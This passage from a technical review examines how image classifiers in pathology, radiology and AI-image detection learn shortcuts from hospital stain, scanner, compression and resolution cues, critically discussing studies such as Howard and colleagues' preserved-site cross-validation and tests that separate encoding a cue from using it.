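Here n(s,f) is the number of patients from hospital s in category f, such as "mutated". N(f) is the total number of patients in that category, and k is the number of folds. The variable m(s,c) is 1 if hospital s is in fold c and 0 if not, and each hospital must be in exactly one fold. The error is zero when every fold has an equal share of every category.

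Suppose four hospitals have 100 patients each, of whom 40, 10, 35 and 15 have a mutation. If the hospitals are divided between two folds, each fold should have 50 patients with the mutation and 150 without. Pairing the first hospital with the second gives this split, so the error is 0. Pairing the first with the third puts 75 patients with the mutation in one fold and 25 in the other, for an error of 2,500. With dozens of hospitals there are too many combinations to try by hand, so the researchers used an optimisation program.

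The program balanced the folds perfectly for 32 of the 58 features being predicted. For seven, at least one fold was off by more than 10 patients in some category. All seven were in colorectal cancer, which had data from fewer hospitals. Others have since adopted the method, and *Surrogate Biomarker Prediction from Whole-Slide Images for Evaluating Overall Survival* extends it to continuous quantities by sorting patients into five bands and balancing the bands across folds.

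In TCGA, the site code on each slide identifies a combination of hospital and cancer type, so a large hospital has many codes. Splitting a collection that covers several cancer types by code could therefore put the same hospital in both the training and test sets. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) had 395 codes in its development data but only 147 hospital names. The study matched codes to names, then kept a separate test set of 45 slides from 19 named sites absent from the development data.

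### What 58 predictions lost

Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict the 58 features with both kinds of cross-validation. Separating the hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, with individual changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Under standard cross-validation, the networks predicted 56 of the features significantly better than chance. With the hospitals separated, the AUROC fell for 51 of those 56 features, and 20 of the 56 were no longer predicted significantly better than chance.

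| Feature | Cancer | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion | Squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Three-year survival without progression | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
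| Three-year survival without progression | Head and neck | 0.614 | 0.548 |

An average AUROC loss of 0.069 is large for predictions from slides, because many published ones score only 0.6 or 0.7, and chance is 0.5. For survival in squamous lung cancer, the loss was 0.104, enough to bring the AUROC below 0.5.

Some of the separated figures are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A network that relies on stain can score this low if the colour it associates with a mutation appears, at the new hospitals, mostly in slides from patients without that mutation. The low figures could also be due to chance. Howard and colleagues point out that some of the mutations are rare, and that the figures for these can swing because there are few cases.

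The mechanism is clearest in predictions of ancestry, because hospitals serve different populations. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. If a network has learned to associate Chicago's stain with African ancestry, it should wrongly predict African ancestry for Chicago's European patients too. Howard and colleagues found significantly more of these errors with standard cross-validation than with preserved-site cross-validation. The 2,206 patches they counted came from just 20 patients, only three of whom had European ancestry, so the result supports the explanation but isn't strong evidence for it.

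### Which features held up, and why

Performance fell least for features a pathologist can see. Separating the hospitals did not change how well the network predicted tumour grade in head and neck cancer, or the status of HER2, a receptor that guides treatment, in breast cancer. It made little difference for grade in kidney cancer, or for oestrogen receptor status, progesterone receptor status and the distinction between lobular and ductal tumours in breast cancer. Grade is a judgement of how abnormal the tissue looks, so the network has a strong genuine cue for predicting it.

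Several genetic features could also still be predicted under preserved-site cross-validation, including TP53 mutations in three cancers, BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer, and microsatellite instability, a failure of DNA repair that visibly changes bowel tumours. Networks from earlier studies had already predicted BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability in colon cancer on slides from outside TCGA, so preserved-site cross-validation agreed with external testing in these cases.

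A feature can also remain detectable because it is only weakly related to the hospital, as mutations in the BRCA genes were. But a strong relationship with the hospital doesn't necessarily make a feature unpredictable. In breast cancer, receptor status and TP53 mutations varied significantly between hospitals, and networks could still predict them at new ones. This seems to depend on whether the tissue itself contains signs of the feature that a network can use instead of the stain.

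Mucinous colorectal cancer, in which the tumour produces large amounts of mucus, is a partial exception. It is easy to see under the microscope, yet its AUROC dropped from 0.788 to 0.712. Howard and colleagues suggest that badly balanced folds could have caused the drop.

Recent foundation models show a similar split. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) took predictions from five of them and compared patients only with others from the same TCGA site code. In the example of hospitals A and B, this would lower the stain-based classifier's AUROC from 0.8 to 0.5, because all the pairs it ranks correctly come from different hospitals. The AUROC fell from 0.84–0.88 to 0.60–0.69 for the number of mutations in a tumour, but by only 0.03 to 0.05 for TP53. Each code covers a single cancer type, so part of the larger fall comes from removing differences between cancer types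 rather than between hospitals.

### The grayscale and colour-augmentation arms

Howard and colleagues repeated the 58 predictions with two strengths of colour augmentation and four ways of standardising the images: Reinhard normalisation, Macenko normalisation, plain grayscale, and grayscale with the brightness levels spread evenly. Light augmentation multiplied hue, saturation and brightness by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Heavy augmentation multiplied only hue and saturation, by factors between 0.7 and 1.3.

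None of these methods eliminated the inflation. Separating the hospitals lowered the AUROC for 91.1% of predictable features with unaltered images, 89.1% with heavy augmentation and 84.6% with grayscale. The drops in AUROC were also smallest with grayscale. The share of features that became undetectable fell more, from 35.7% with unaltered images to between 17.5% (Macenko) and 26.8% (Reinhard) with the other methods.

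Grayscale looks slightly better here than it should. If converting the images stops a network from predicting a feature at all, separating the hospitals can't lower the score for that feature further, so the feature isn't counted. The 84.6% probably represents 44 of 52 predictable features, compared with 56 in colour. Howard and colleagues warn that grayscale is likely to discard some relevant biological information along with the stain.

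The heavy augmentation was also only moderately strong. For the purple nucleus in the earlier grayscale example, it shifts the hue by up to 0.225 of the colour wheel, about as far as SimCLR does. But it changes saturation much less than SimCLR does and doesn't change brightness, so a network could still tell a darkly stained slide from a pale one. The result from this arm therefore can't rule out that stronger augmentation would do more. Howard and colleagues still recommend normalisation and augmentation, because other studies found that these methods improve accuracy at new hospitals.

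### Does separating hospitals also remove real biology?

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their stains, and preserved-site cross-validation removes both differences. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide a true link between tissue and outcome if the link occurs at only one hospital. For example, breast tumours in African American women are more often high-grade and more often lack all three of the usual receptors, so tissue could contain real information about ancestry. But whenever the University of Chicago is in the test fold, the network has to be trained on slides from hospitals where patients of African ancestry are in the minority.

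Some differences between patients are visible on slides. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to distinguish melanoma patients aged 48 or under from those over 78, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, probably because ageing changes the structure of the skin. If one hospital treats older patients than another, their ages form part of its site signature. The overview *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* describes separating technical from biological causes as an unsolved problem and adds that completely removing the technical ones is rarely feasible.

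Howard and colleagues respond partly with evidence that biology plays the smaller role. Clinical variables identified hospitals poorly, and in the simulation the stain overrode receptor status. AUROCs fell even when the folds were perfectly balanced, so uneven case numbers can't be the general explanation. Features with a clear basis in tissue mostly survived, which would be surprising if the method routinely destroyed real signals.

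Howard and colleagues also call the reason for the decline debatable, but say the method is useful either way for anticipating how a network will perform on outside data. Even a real link won't help patients elsewhere if it exists at only one hospital. As further support from external tests, they cite work by Fu and colleagues in which up to 32% of the genetic changes that were predictable in TCGA breast cancers were undetectable in two outside collections.

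This second argument is convincing for a developer who wants to know whether a model will work at a new hospital. But the average loss of 0.069 doesn't measure the effect of staining alone, because it also reflects differences in scanning, tissue processing and patients. Howard and colleagues also note that JPEG quality has confounded other work on TCGA.

There is some evidence that much of the information identifying a slide's hospital can be removed without making it harder to find slides of the same cancer type. *Bias reduction in representation of histopathology images using deep feature selection* used an evolutionary algorithm to keep the DenseNet outputs that helped to find such slides and drop those that helped to identify the hospital. Accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 69% to 32%, while the cancer-type searches improved.

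### The same tumours, stained eight months apart

The best way to isolate the effect of slide preparation is to prepare the same tumours twice. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Impact of Stain Variation and Color Normalization for Prognostic Predictions in Pathology*, using lung tumours from 154 patients, 63 of whom later developed metastases in the brain or elsewhere in the central nervous system. One laboratory cut and stained a slice of each tumour, then did the same with the adjacent slice eight months later, and the first batch came out darker.

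The researchers trained ResNet-18 on one batch to predict metastasis, then tested it on patients it had not seen, using both batches:

| Training batch | Colour correction | AUROC, same batch | AUROC, other batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| First | Conventional normalisation | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| First | Image-generating network | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Second | None | 0.74 | 0.52 |
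| Second | Conventional normalisation | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Second | Image-generating network | 0.87 | 0.52 |

The test patients were the same, so differences between patients can't explain the gap. The network's accuracy depended almost entirely on the batch. Each test fold had only 18 patients with metastases and 18 without, so chance alone moves a fold's AUROC by about 0.1. The individual figures are therefore imprecise, but the gap appears in both directions and with every colour correction.

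Each batch contained slides from patients who developed metastases and patients who didn't, all prepared in the same laboratory within a short time, so the overall shade of the stain couldn't show who would develop them. The network therefore probably didn't use a stain shortcut like the one in the example of hospitals A and B. It may have learned a real feature of the tumours that it could recognise only in one staining. Performance can fall at a new hospital for the same reason, so the losses in TCGA don't all have to come from networks that used the hospital as a stand-in for the answer.

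Normalisation raised scores more within a batch than across batches. A developer who checked only the within-batch scores would have thought the model had improved from 0.81 to 0.96. Lin, Zhou and colleagues noticed that the dark stain hid detail inside the nuclei, which no recolouring can restore, and that the image-generating network changed how the nuclei looked. They suspect the stain caused the failure, although a second slice can also differ in thickness. The training included random rotations, flips and crops but no colour jitter, so the experiment did not test whether jitter would have helped.

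Lin, Zhou and colleagues suggest moving away from H&E staining for such networks. Their 154 patients are too few to justify such a drastic change, and other predictions tolerate stain changes much better. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) tested 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, 300 of which the researchers had trained on TCGA using foundation models. The test slides came from 738 patients in SurGen, a collection not used to train the models. The researchers estimated the two dyes in each slide and recoloured it to imitate four real staining conditions: pale staining, dark staining, dye colours that are more alike, and dye colours that are more distinct.

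On the original slides, the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Each model's AUROC differed by between 0.007 and 0.079 between its best and worst staining conditions. The median change was at most 0.6 percentage points in every condition, though one model lost nearly 8 points when the dye colours became more alike.

Microsatellite instability was also among the features that held up in TCGA. Its visible signs in the tissue may help explain this, and so may the foundation models. But recolouring is a less demanding test than cutting and staining a tumour again, because it leaves the tissue structure unchanged. AUROC can also miss the effect of a stain, because it depends only on how patients are ranked. If a darker stain raises every patient's score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same but more patients cross the threshold for a positive result.

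## Can resolution, compression and scanner traces serve as shortcuts too?

Recolouring a slide changes its stain but not its resolution, compression or scanner traces, all of which networks can detect. The best evidence that networks also rely on these cues comes from outside medicine, from programs built to tell AI-generated images from photographs. In medical imaging, researchers have shown that a network can identify the scanner or source collection almost perfectly, but they have rarely isolated the effect of these cues on a diagnosis.

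### How resizing leaves a trace

Most networks take images of one fixed size, so developers have to make images from different sources fit. If they cut patches 224 pixels wide from scans at 0.5 and 0.25 micrometres per pixel, nuclei look twice as wide in the finer scans. If most of the tumour slides come from the finer scanner, a network can use the larger nuclei to predict "tumour". This cue is hard to rule out because tumour nuclei often really are enlarged.

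Developers can instead cut patches that cover the same area of tissue and resize them to a common input size, but this changes the form of the cue without removing it. Patches from the finer scanner are then 448 pixels wide, and software shrinks them to 224 so that the nuclei match in size. If the software averages each group of four pixels into one, it halves any noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, so a standard deviation of 10 becomes 5. Shrinking also puts the edges of JPEG's 8-pixel blocks on every fourth pixel instead of every eighth. Patches from the coarser scanner keep their original noise and block spacing. Enlarging those patches instead would leave them blurrier than the others.

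### Resolution also carries diagnostic detail

A network can do better on sharper images because they show more detail, without using a shortcut. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, trained the same network design on 112,120 chest X-rays at five sizes. The average AUROC over 14 findings rose from 0.775 at 64 pixels across to 0.827 at 256 and 0.842 at 1,024. For nodules, small spots that can blur away in a shrunken image, it rose from 0.669 to 0.803. Within each experiment, all the images had the same size whether or not the patient was ill, so size could not indicate the label and the gain most likely came from visible detail.

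Wollek and colleagues also suggest that low resolution forces networks to use spurious features. They compared saliency maps, which highlight the regions that most influenced a prediction, with boxes drawn around the findings. No map matched a nodule at 256 pixels or less, while 61% did at 1,024 pixels. Yet the network still reached an AUROC of 0.761 for nodules at 256 pixels, which suggests it was using something other than the nodules themselves.

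That evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 18 test images had a box around a nodule, and the average box covered about 0.5% of the image. A highlighted region counted as a match only if its overlap with the box was at least 10% of the area the two covered together. With a box of average size, a region larger than about 5% of the image would fail even if it was centred on the nodule, and low-resolution maps are coarse enough that they may highlight regions that large. For enlarged hearts, the share of matches instead fell from 96% at 256 pixels to 54% at 1,024, while the AUROC hardly changed.

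Input size can also affect accuracy when the amount of detail stays the same. Teh and Taylor (2022), in *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution*, enlarged tissue patches from 96 to 448 pixels by interpolation, which adds no information. With 2,000 training images, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.0%. Enlargement makes each of the network's small filters cover less tissue, which seems to help the network use detail that was already there. A higher score at a larger input size therefore doesn't prove that the images contain more detail or that the network is using a shortcut.

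### Detectors of AI-generated images

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that networks use compression and image size. The paper examines GenImage, a large benchmark for telling photographs from images made by eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files of many sizes, mostly saved at quality 96 (lower numbers mean more detail is lost). The generated images are PNG files, which lose no detail, and each generator produces images of one fixed size. A detector could therefore do well on this benchmark by looking for JPEG traces.

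The researchers trained ResNet-50 detectors on the benchmark, then compressed the generated test images. The detectors classified many of the compressed images as photographs. This doesn't prove that they relied on JPEG traces, because compression could also have destroyed real signs of generation. The researchers therefore repeated the test by compressing previously uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such signs. Compression still made a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney more likely to classify the photographs as real. It did so for 80.5% of them before compression, 94.8% at JPEG quality 95 and all of them at quality 60.

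Image size was also a cue. The detectors took images at 224 pixels, so resizing roughly halved a typical 450-pixel photograph but barely shrank a 256-pixel generated image. To see whether size mattered, Grommelt and colleagues retrained the detectors on equally compressed images and tested them on photographs of different sizes. The detectors tended to do worst on photographs about as large as the generated images they had trained on. For example, one trained on 128-pixel BigGAN images recognised most photographs as real, except very small ones.

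The researchers then removed both cues from the training data. They kept only photographs saved at quality 96 and measuring 450 to 550 pixels on each side. They paired these with an equal number of 512-pixel generated images, compressed at the same quality, and cropped everything to 450 pixels before resizing. This left about 75,000 training images instead of 320,000, but accuracy across the eight generators improved:

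| Detector | Accuracy, original training data | Accuracy, matched training data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T (a vision transformer) | 74.1% | 85.8% |

Accuracy fell in some cases, and these drops support the same explanation. Detectors trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion lost about 7 percentage points on images from Wukong, apparently because the two generators' images are the same size and this had inflated the earlier score.

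Matching compression alone improved accuracy on other generators only slightly. Most of the gain came when the researchers also matched size, but they changed the cropping and balanced the subjects shown at the same time. The gain of 11 percentage points therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Earlier work had found that random JPEG compression during training makes detectors more robust. Grommelt and colleagues argue that it can't fully remove the cue, although they don't test this separately. Random compression makes the quality of the photographs and generated images overlap more without making it equal. It also compresses the photographs a second time and the generated images only once, and the second compression leaves its own traces, so applying the same augmentation to both groups can still leave a difference between them.

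Later studies of detectors have changed their tests to account for compression. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs, and finds that some leading methods behave inconsistently between the two. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a test collection in which neither the photographs nor the generated images have JPEG compression, and a version of GenImage in which both have about the same JPEG quality.

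### Scanners and acquisition settings in medical images

The clearest medical evidence on scanners comes from part of the melanoma study by Schmitt and colleagues. They scanned the same 54 glass slides on a Zeiss and a Hamamatsu scanner, so the tissue, stain and patients were identical. They also shrank the Zeiss images from 0.22 micrometres per pixel to match the Hamamatsu images at 0.23. ResNet-50 still identified the scanner with a balanced accuracy of 100%, even from single patches, compared with 50% for guessing.

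The researchers corrected for the difference in pixel size, so it can't explain this result, but the correction itself might partly explain it. They resampled only the Zeiss images, which softens them slightly, and a network could have learned to detect that softening. Resampling the images from both scanners by similar amounts would have been a fairer test.

Schmitt and colleagues also trained networks to tell in which of two years an institute had prepared a slide. Balanced accuracy ranged from 56.1% to 83.5%, depending on the institute and the years. At Kiel, the network separated 2015 from 2017 well but did little better than guessing for 2016 and 2018. The researchers suggest that laboratories change their procedures abruptly, while tissue and dye fade slowly. If so, a shortcut can arise within a single hospital, for example if most of its tumour slides are older than its healthy ones.

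These networks were trained to predict the scanner or the date. Their success shows that the images contain these cues, but a network trained to diagnose melanoma might not use them. However, Schmitt and colleagues deliberately kept the training short so that the networks would learn only prominent cues, and the scanner was the most prominent. They advise developers to balance known variables such as the scanner across the categories, but add that nobody can balance every such variable.

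There is much less evidence on compression from pathology than from AI-image detectors. The experiments by Howard and colleagues don't separate JPEG quality from the rest of the site signature. Compression often happens inside the scanner. In *Identification of “BRAF-Positive” Cases Based on Whole-Slide Image Analysis*, the scanner's software saved slides from a bowel cancer trial as JPEG at 80% quality, and the researchers then exported them as TIFF files. A developer who receives such a file can't tell from its format that the image has lost detail, although the edges of the JPEG blocks may still be there.

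X-ray machine settings can serve as a shortcut, just as staining can on slides. Lotter (2024), cited in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), found that acquisition settings affect how networks recognise a patient's race in chest X-rays. Mitigating their influence reduced underdiagnosis bias, in which a model misses disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Such a cue can do harm even within one hospital if the settings differ between groups of patients. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 models that learned to recognise the institution instead of the disease.

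### Mammograms from three collections

Cancers are rare in screening programmes, so developers are tempted to add cases from elsewhere. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested whether this helps. They started with 5,997 screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, nearly all normal, and added abnormal cases from two public collections, CBIS-DDSM (scanned X-ray films) and CMMD (digital mammograms from China). Neither collection has normal exams, so every outside image in the training set was abnormal, and a network could label these images correctly just by detecting that they came from outside.

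Identical preprocessing cropped each image to the breast, blacked out the background, turned every breast to face the same way and rescaled the pixel values to run from 0 to 1. A classifier trained to identify which collection each image came from still did so almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.9998. Rescaling sets the darkest and brightest values but leaves film grain, detector noise and the manufacturer's contrast processing in place.

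The researchers then trained classifiers to find abnormal images and tested them in two ways. One test set contained only images from Newfoundland. The others had the same source of normal images, with outside cases among the abnormal ones:

| Training data | AUROC, Newfoundland only | Sensitivity, Newfoundland only | AUROC, outside cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland | 0.737 | 0.66 | not tested |
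| With CMMD cases | 0.644 | 0.55 | 0.653 |
| With CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.651 |
| With both | 0.620 | 0.53 | 0.648 |

Adding outside cases made the classifier worse at detecting abnormal images. At the same threshold, its sensitivity (the share of abnormal images it caught) fell, so that it missed nearly half of them instead of a third. The drops in AUROC were statistically significant, but the test treated the four views of each exam as independent, which somewhat overstates the certainty of the result.

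Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the outside cases pushed the classifier towards recognising an image's source instead of disease. This is hard to reconcile with the last column of the table. All the normal images in those tests came from Newfoundland, so a classifier that recognised outside images should have scored nearly all of them above the normal ones, giving an AUROC close to 1 for the outside cases. For the overall AUROC to stay near 0.65, outside cases could have made up only about 3% to 7% of the abnormal test images. If they made up more, the classifier made little use of the images' origin, even though its inputs contained that information.

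The makeup of the training batches may be a simpler cause. The researchers put 20 abnormal images into every batch of 80, whatever the source, so outside cases, many with obvious tumours, would have replaced subtler ones from Newfoundland. The classifier would then have trained less on the findings it had to detect in the test. This would also explain why sensitivity fell while specificity, the share of normal images classified correctly, hardly changed.

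The training included light augmentation (rotations of up to 10 degrees, small shifts, and changes of scale and contrast of up to 10%), which did not prevent the loss. However, the researchers froze the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, and trained only a linear classifier on its outputs. Augmentation could therefore change how much weight the classifier gave to each feature, but it couldn't make the features themselves less sensitive to film grain. The result provides little evidence about what stronger augmentation would do when the whole network is trained.

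The study does not show how much resolution contributed either, because the collections also differ in their patients, mix of cases and use of film. There is little direct evidence that resolution alone acts as a shortcut in medical images. Howard and colleagues equalised the micrometres per pixel before training, as did Schmitt and colleagues, and Wollek and colleagues gave all their images the same size. Şirin and colleagues found that shrinking images makes networks depend more on average colour, but they shrank the images in every category alike.

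A direct test could adapt the planted-stain experiment of Howard and colleagues. Using slides from one hospital and one scanner, researchers would shrink and re-enlarge a chosen share of the tumour images and measure how the AUROC changes as that share grows. Until someone does this, the case for resolution as a medical shortcut rests on the mechanism and on results from detectors of AI-generated images.

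### Tiny crops from 13 cancer benchmarks

If images contain a cue unrelated to disease, a network might find it in a piece of background. Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, tested this on 13 public cancer benchmarks, including tissue slides, skin photographs, ultrasound and CT scans. They cut five squares of 20 by 20 pixels from every image, one at each corner and one in the centre, and trained four standard networks on the full images and on each set of squares. Accuracy on the squares reached 93%. The researchers take this as a sign of bias because they regard the squares as having no useful medical content.

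They compare their accuracies with 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two equally common categories, but in most of these benchmarks one category is much more common than the other. The 93% figure comes from DermaMNIST, a collection of skin photographs, where all four networks scored 93.42% on all four corners. Every network would get this score if it gave every square the more common label and that label was correct for 93.42% of the test images. Different networks that had found real cues in different parts of the image would be very unlikely to agree to the second decimal.

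Okonoda and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with equal numbers of images in each category, but the published results show that at least some of the test sets stayed unbalanced. On the skin collection ISIC-2018, the networks reached about 63% accuracy on the squares but detected only 2% to 8% of the cancers. On a balanced test set, accuracy is the average of the share of cancers detected and the share of healthy cases recognised, so a network that detected 8% of the cancers could reach at most (8 + 100) / 2 = 54%. On the bowel tissue collection PathMNIST, one network gave every square from three of the corners the same label and scored 81.36%, so 81.36% of the test images must have had that label.

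This also makes the best "balanced" result hard to interpret. With 458 DermaMNIST images in each category, accuracy on the background squares was often above 90%. That would be strong evidence of a cue in the background if the test set was balanced too, but if it kept its original proportions, always choosing the more common label would score as well. The balanced results for ultrasound don't help resolve this, because they repeat the ISIC-2018 numbers with different row labels. On ISIC-2019, most of the balanced results for the squares were close to 50% or below.

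For tissue, the premise is doubtful. A slide patch usually has no empty background, so a square from its corner still shows stained tissue. At 0.5 micrometres per pixel, a square 20 pixels wide can hold a whole nucleus. A pathologist couldn't make a diagnosis from it, but its colour and texture can indicate whether it comes from fat, mucus or densely packed tumour cells. The four networks scored 85% or more on squares from a collection of breast tissue patches, compared with more than 89% on the full patches. Real differences in the tissue could explain the score on the squares even if class balance doesn't.

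The tissue collections may also contain a technical cue. BreakHis, another of the 13 benchmarks, has 7,909 images from only 82 patients, or about 96 per patient. Okonoda and colleagues describe a standard random split into training and test images and don't mention keeping each patient's images together. If they split by image, a network could identify a patient's slide by its stain and give the diagnosis it had learned for that patient in training. On BreakHis images at 40× magnification, though, the networks scored only between 55% and 73% on the squares before the researchers balanced the categories. Labelling everything malignant would be right about 68% of the time, so there was little accuracy above that baseline to explain.

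## How can one tell whether a model uses a cue or merely contains it?

A network's internal features can contain information about a slide's stain or scanner even when that information has no effect on the diagnosis. In most classifiers, the last step is a weighted sum of features. Suppose one feature measures how crowded the nuclei are, another measures how purple the patch is, and the tumour score is 3 × crowding + 0 × purple. You could identify the stain from the features, but a more purple stain wouldn't change the score. If the second weight were 2, the features would contain the same information about the stain, but the stain would affect the score.

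A network can't use a cue that it doesn't encode, so finding the cue in its features is a reason to look further. It is not proof of a shortcut. Researchers have five main tests:

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a new classifier to read the cue from the network's features | Whether the features contain the cue |
| Editing | Change the cue in a test image | Whether the output responds to that change |
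| Varying the link | Train networks on data in which cue and disease are linked to different degrees | How strong a link makes networks use the cue |
| Subgroup testing | Score the model among patients who are alike in the cue | How much of the overall score depended on the cue |
| Shortcut testing | Make the cue easier or harder to learn during training | Whether errors depend on how strongly the network encodes the cue |

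### Probing works even on untrained networks

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the features of a network whose weights are fixed. A high score doesn't show that the network uses a cue, or even that it learned the cue in training. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed three networks of the same design on brain MRI scans of 546 people from six sites. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe's score for identifying the site was 0.948 for a network pretrained on brain scans, 0.926 for one pretrained on CT scans, and 0.956 for one with random weights.

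Rahbar also shrank each scan to 12 by 12 by 12 points and trained the probe on those values, without a network. The probe scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for the person's sex. The coarsest properties of the scan are therefore enough to identify the site, and a network can pass them on without having learned anything. Rahbar recommends also running every probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw image.

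Combining many detection methods reduces false alarms but doesn't settle whether a model uses the cue. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, compared 13 methods and found that three always reported a shortcut in artificial data that had none. These false alarms disappeared when at least 7 of the 12 methods suited to the artificial data had to agree. But the framework defines a shortcut as any attribute that the features reveal beyond what the diagnosis explains, which describes encoding rather than use. The robustness index, which measures whether a pathology model's features group patches by tissue or by hospital, has the same limitation.

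### Changing the cue in a test image

Editing the image is a more direct test of use. If recolouring a patch changes the diagnosis, the output depends on something the recolouring altered. The result is clearest when the edit can't have damaged real evidence. For example, Grommelt and colleagues compressed photographs of faces, which contained no signs of AI generation for the compression to damage.

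A model whose predictions don't change when an image is edited may still fail on real images, because the edit may not resemble the real difference. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained simple classifiers to recognise white blood cells from the outputs of 15 frozen networks. One network, a foundation model for blood cells called DinoBloom, was robust to simulated stain changes. But on images from a different scanner, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over cell types) of the largest version tested fell from 0.997 to 0.552. That version recognised at most a fifth of the lymphocytes and classified the rest as neutrophils.

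This failure doesn't have to involve a shortcut. The classifiers had trained on images from a single type of scanner, so the scanner couldn't indicate the cell type. Editing the stain didn't change whatever difference between the collections caused the errors.

### Varying the link between device and disease

Researchers can also control how closely a cue and a disease go together in the training data. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, using photoacoustic imaging, in which laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound. Their participants, 153 patients with narrowed leg arteries and 142 healthy volunteers, were scanned on two devices of the same model. After the researchers corrected the images for broken sensors, noise and other known differences, a network could still identify the device with an AUROC of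 1.0. A network given only a 3-millimetre square at a single wavelength still reached 0.74.

They then trained disease classifiers on sets of 96 people. In every set, half the people were ill and half were scanned on each of the two devices. Only the number of ill people scanned on each device varied between sets. The phi coefficient φ measures the link between device and disease. With equal halves, its size is the difference between the two devices' disease rates, so φ is 0.5 if 75% of people on one device are ill and 25% on the other. Hospitals A and B, with tumour rates of 80% and 20%, would have a φ of 0.6.

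Bender and colleagues tested each classifier on data with various links:

| Strength of link in training | AUROC, same link in test | AUROC, no link in test | AUROC, link fully reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75–0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A developer who tested only on data with the same link would have thought the classifier was improving, when it was in fact losing its ability to detect the disease. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 0.1 either side for most of the no-link results, so the drop from 0.77 to 0.74 could be chance, but the trend across the table is much harder to explain by chance.

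The classifiers trained without a link between device and disease show that a model can encode a cue without using it. Their early and middle layers still contained clear information about the device, but their accuracy hardly depended on how device and disease were linked in the test data. Because the training data were balanced, the device didn't help predict disease, though the images still contained information about it.

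The thresholds may not carry over to other tasks. The disease was hard to detect (an AUROC of about 0.77) and the device was easy to detect, which favours the shortcut. Bender and colleagues also note that the two devices were different versions of the same model, so two devices of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* reports a similar result for a cue planted in retinal scans. Some of the scans contained drusen, deposits that can be a sign of eye disease. The researchers applied a filter that imitates acquisition noise, so that its presence matched that of drusen in 95% of training images. The AUROC was 0.74 when they reversed this link in the test images, 0.92 when they removed the link, and 0.99 when no test image had the filter. A test on new data can therefore miss a shortcut if the cue is the same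 in every image, because the cue then can't affect how the images rank.

Showing the network the rare combinations more often in training raised the AUROC on the reversed data from 0.74 to 0.90. A probe still detected the filter in 80% of cases, down from 84%. The network had become much less dependent on the filter while encoding it almost as clearly. The AUROCs varied considerably between training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

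### SpurBreast and the strongest possible link

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, made the link total. They used breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients from one hospital and trained networks to tell image slices that contain a tumour from slices that don't. In one experiment, every tumour slice in the training and validation data came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla scanner. The test set contained both kinds of slice from 150 randomly chosen patients. They repeated this with other features and two network designs, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

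| Feature linked to the label | Validation accuracy (same link) | Test accuracy (no link) |
|---|---|---|
| None, 150 training patients | 71–75% | 77–79% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Upside-down images | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |

The networks trained on field strength had 400 patients to learn from, more than the networks in the table that had no planted link, so a lack of data can't explain their failure. Ten repetitions with different patients gave nearly the same result. Won and colleagues say people can't tell the two scanners' images apart by eye.

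Ethnicity, menopause and type of surgery were also perfectly correlated with the label, but did much less damage. A perfect correlation is therefore not enough to make a network depend on a feature. The feature also has to be easy to extract, as Hermann and colleagues' distinction between predictivity and availability suggests.

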